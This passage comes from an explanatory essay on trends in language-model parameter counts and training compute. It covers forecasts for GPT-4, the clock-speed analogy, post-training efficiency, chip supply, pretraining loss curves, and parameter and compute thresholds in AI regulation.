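| Compute, 3.2-fold a year (all notable models before GPT-3) | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 times too low |
| Compute, 6.9-fold a year (largest models before GPT-3) | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 times too high |

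Epoch AI fitted the fourfold and fivefold growth rates to data that included GPT-4, so those rows benefit from hindsight and only the last two rows are a fair test. The last two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly nine, but even the worse one is much more accurate than the forecast for size.

Extrapolating the 2.2-fold annual growth in size from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG would have given 1.6 trillion parameters for GPT-4, close to the leaked total. The match is largely a coincidence, because the trend describes dense models and GPT-4 is reportedly sparse.

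### Whether the break was foreseeable

The forecasters of 2020 and 2021 had better reasons for their forecasts than the past trend in parameter counts. Under the best available scaling law, most new compute should go into making models larger, and GPT-3 had just confirmed the law's prediction for loss. Compute also seemed to be growing fast enough for their forecasts. In 2018 OpenAI had estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. If all of that growth had gone into parameters, a model with 100 trillion parameters would have been possible in early 2023, the date Huang gave. At Epoch AI's later estimate for the same period, 6.9-fold a year, it would have been possible by September 2023.

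Under the same scaling law, however, only part of any new compute should go into size. If compute grows 6.9-fold a year, the law's allocation rule implies that model sizes grow 4.1-fold a year and reach 100 trillion parameters in late 2024. The law also implied that text would become the limit at around a trillion parameters, and that a far larger model trained on the usual 300 billion tokens would barely improve on GPT-3.

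By October 2021 the slowdown after GPT-3 was visible too, and a forecaster could reasonably have doubted the tenfold rule.

It was much harder to foresee that the best models would shrink. DeepMind needed more than 400 training runs to establish the new rule, and the 2020 runs had pointed toward larger models. The rapid growth in demand that made small models attractive began only after ChatGPT. A careful forecaster in 2021 might have predicted a dense model of one to several trillion parameters by 2023, which would also have been wrong, though by much less.

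### The comparison with processor clock speed

In April 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release, Altman compared the race for more parameters to the race for faster processor clocks, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. Its performance depends on two quantities:

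instructions per second = clock speed × instructions per step

Manufacturers advertised clock speed, and for years buyers used it to compare computers. Intel designed the Pentium 4, released in 2000, to run at a high clock speed even though this reduced the work done per clock cycle, so a competing chip with a slower clock could be just as fast. Parameter count was similarly easy to quote, but it was only one of the two factors multiplied to estimate training compute. It was useful for comparing models only while the other factor, the amount of training text, stayed about the same.

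Clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2004, when the Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz and Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. The power that a chip uses for switching is proportional to

voltage² × clock speed

Manufacturers had kept chips cool by lowering the voltage with each generation. Once they could not lower it much further, a faster clock meant more heat, so they put several processor cores on each chip instead of raising clock speeds. Performance continued to improve. Language models likewise continued to improve after 2021 while the largest dense models grew little.

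Altman's comparison of parameter counts to processor clock speeds is weaker on causes and on what happened afterwards. Heat physically limits clock speeds, whereas developers could have trained larger models in 2022 but chose not to because the compute was better spent on training with more text. Two decades after clock speeds levelled off, the fastest desktop processors run at only about 6 gigahertz. Parameter counts paused for a much shorter time, and the total counts of open-weight models grew about 2.5-fold a year from late 2024. Extra parameters are also useful because they help models recall more obscure facts. Altman was right that parameter count had become a poor measure of progress, but wrong if he meant that model sizes would level off as clock speeds had.

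### Doubts about training compute

Training compute may now be losing its value as a proxy too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. Each previous generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much as the one before. GPT-5 still scored higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability index, with 150.0 compared to 137.6.

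The reason is post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use reinforcement learning in post-training to teach models to reason. Until 2024, most models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At that earlier ratio, tripling post-training compute adds only 2% to the total compute, while tripling pretraining compute nearly triples it.

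In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by cutting pretraining to $20 million and leaving post-training unchanged. The total falls about ninefold, though the saving varies between tests and the estimate rests on limited data.

DeepSeek's models, whose sizes are published, show the effect. The company made DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning and released it less than a month after V3, with the same number of parameters. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, 6.6 points higher than V3. Training compute does not include the extra inference that reasoning models need.

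#### Reasons to expect only a pause

GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, but its test scores do not suggest that pretraining had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024 to estimate how test scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored on or above the extrapolated trend. The result is similar on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4. Between the smallest and largest versions of Llama 3.1, scores on the index rose by roughly 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. Part of GPT-4.5's gain probably came from two years of improvements in methods.

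Epoch AI also argued that post-training could not keep producing gains with little compute. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. After that, tripling it would mean roughly tripling a large part of the whole budget.

A shortage of chips was another temporary cause. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the old pattern. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had around 500,000 and needed many of them to serve users. Training a model with 100 times the compute every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. He thought that doing so every three years might be feasible, since capacity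 would need to grow almost fivefold a year. He did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

#### Evidence from 2026

Chips are no longer so scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, a fifth of that capacity could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about twelve weeks. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for inference in 2025, a larger share than in 2024.

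But the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If no run was larger, the record has grown only about 2.7-fold a year since GPT-4. Developers may well have kept larger runs secret, so estimates of compute suffer from the same lack of disclosure as estimates of size.

In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Sam McCandlish, who had worked on the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including post-training, and many of them far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). These models therefore used less than five times GPT-4's compute. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, a mid-2026 model would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷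 FLOP, at least 40 times as much as these models.

McCandlish said "most", so there may be exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, the user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Such guesses can change a lot with new information. Nesov's earlier essay *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* had put Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and after McCandlish's statement he halved his estimate of the compute behind the smaller Opus 4 models.

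Pretraining itself seems to have recovered. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's measurements of its models' loss on code they had not seen, taken before post-training and going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as support for his view that pretraining has not plateaued.

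The older part of the curve supports the account of GPT-5 given above. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between had come from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5, with its much larger pretraining run, was the exception. He also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend in the curve could be a measurement artefact. The set of test code is small, and OpenAI's models have not all used the same tokenizer. Mowshowitz thought an artefact unlikely.

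Better methods also lower the loss, so the faster fall does not prove that developers have gone back to much larger runs. Nesov guesses that improvements in 2026 had about the same effect as tripling compute. Those who called the pause temporary were right about pretraining, but it is unclear whether growth in compute per model has returned to its old rate. OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute, so nobody can check Epoch AI's prediction that it would exceed GPT-4.5's.

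Pachocki proposed that developers use loss to agree on common safety limits. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study with McCandlish, replied with Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss would not have captured most of what made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.

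#### Which compute to count

"Training compute" usually means only the final run, which leaves out experiments. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but by Epoch AI's rough estimate, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, most of it for experiments. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the small one's total. A developer's total compute avoids these problems and is still growing quickly, but it includes inference and isn't specific to any one model.

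Growth in total compute may slow as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, which they can do only until they use most of the available chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, model size would grow about 1.6-fold a year under the 2022 rule. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

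### Parameters and compute in law

In 2023 and 2024, policymakers used both parameter count and training compute to decide which models were powerful enough to regulate. President Biden signed US Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required at least tens of billions of parameters and the potential to pose serious risks to security. But the order's reporting duty initially applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California also used the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, a law on the most powerful models that it passed later that year.

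Falcon-180B could qualify under the size criterion but Llama 3 8B could not, even though Llama 3 8B scored higher on Epoch AI's index (116.3 versus 111.7). The compute threshold covered neither model, and probably no model that existed when Biden signed the order.

In the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, recital 98 states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as general-purpose. Article 51 presumes that the stricter rules on "systemic risk" cover a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also consider the number of parameters, among other criteria, when it decides whether those rules cover other models.

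The Commission's July 2025 guidelines replaced the billion-parameter test with a compute test for practical purposes. A model is normally general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission considered this roughly the amount of compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the 6 × N × D formula, the data would be about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, so a model can meet one test but not the other.

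| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 1 billion parameters | Over 10²³ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | yes | no | no |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | yes | no | no |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10²³ | yes | yes | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | yes | yes | just under |

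DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute figure covers only pretraining. The Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release, so the model may well exceed it. It scored 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, 20 points more than Llama 3.1 405B, which clearly exceeds the threshold.

Whether a model near a compute threshold falls above or below it can depend on the estimation method. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP because it outperformed an earlier model for which the developer had reported that amount.

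McCandlish's disclosure raised the same problem for the higher threshold, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. The LessWrong user backslashN, who started the discussion there, argued that this was bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need less compute than the agreements would cover. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.
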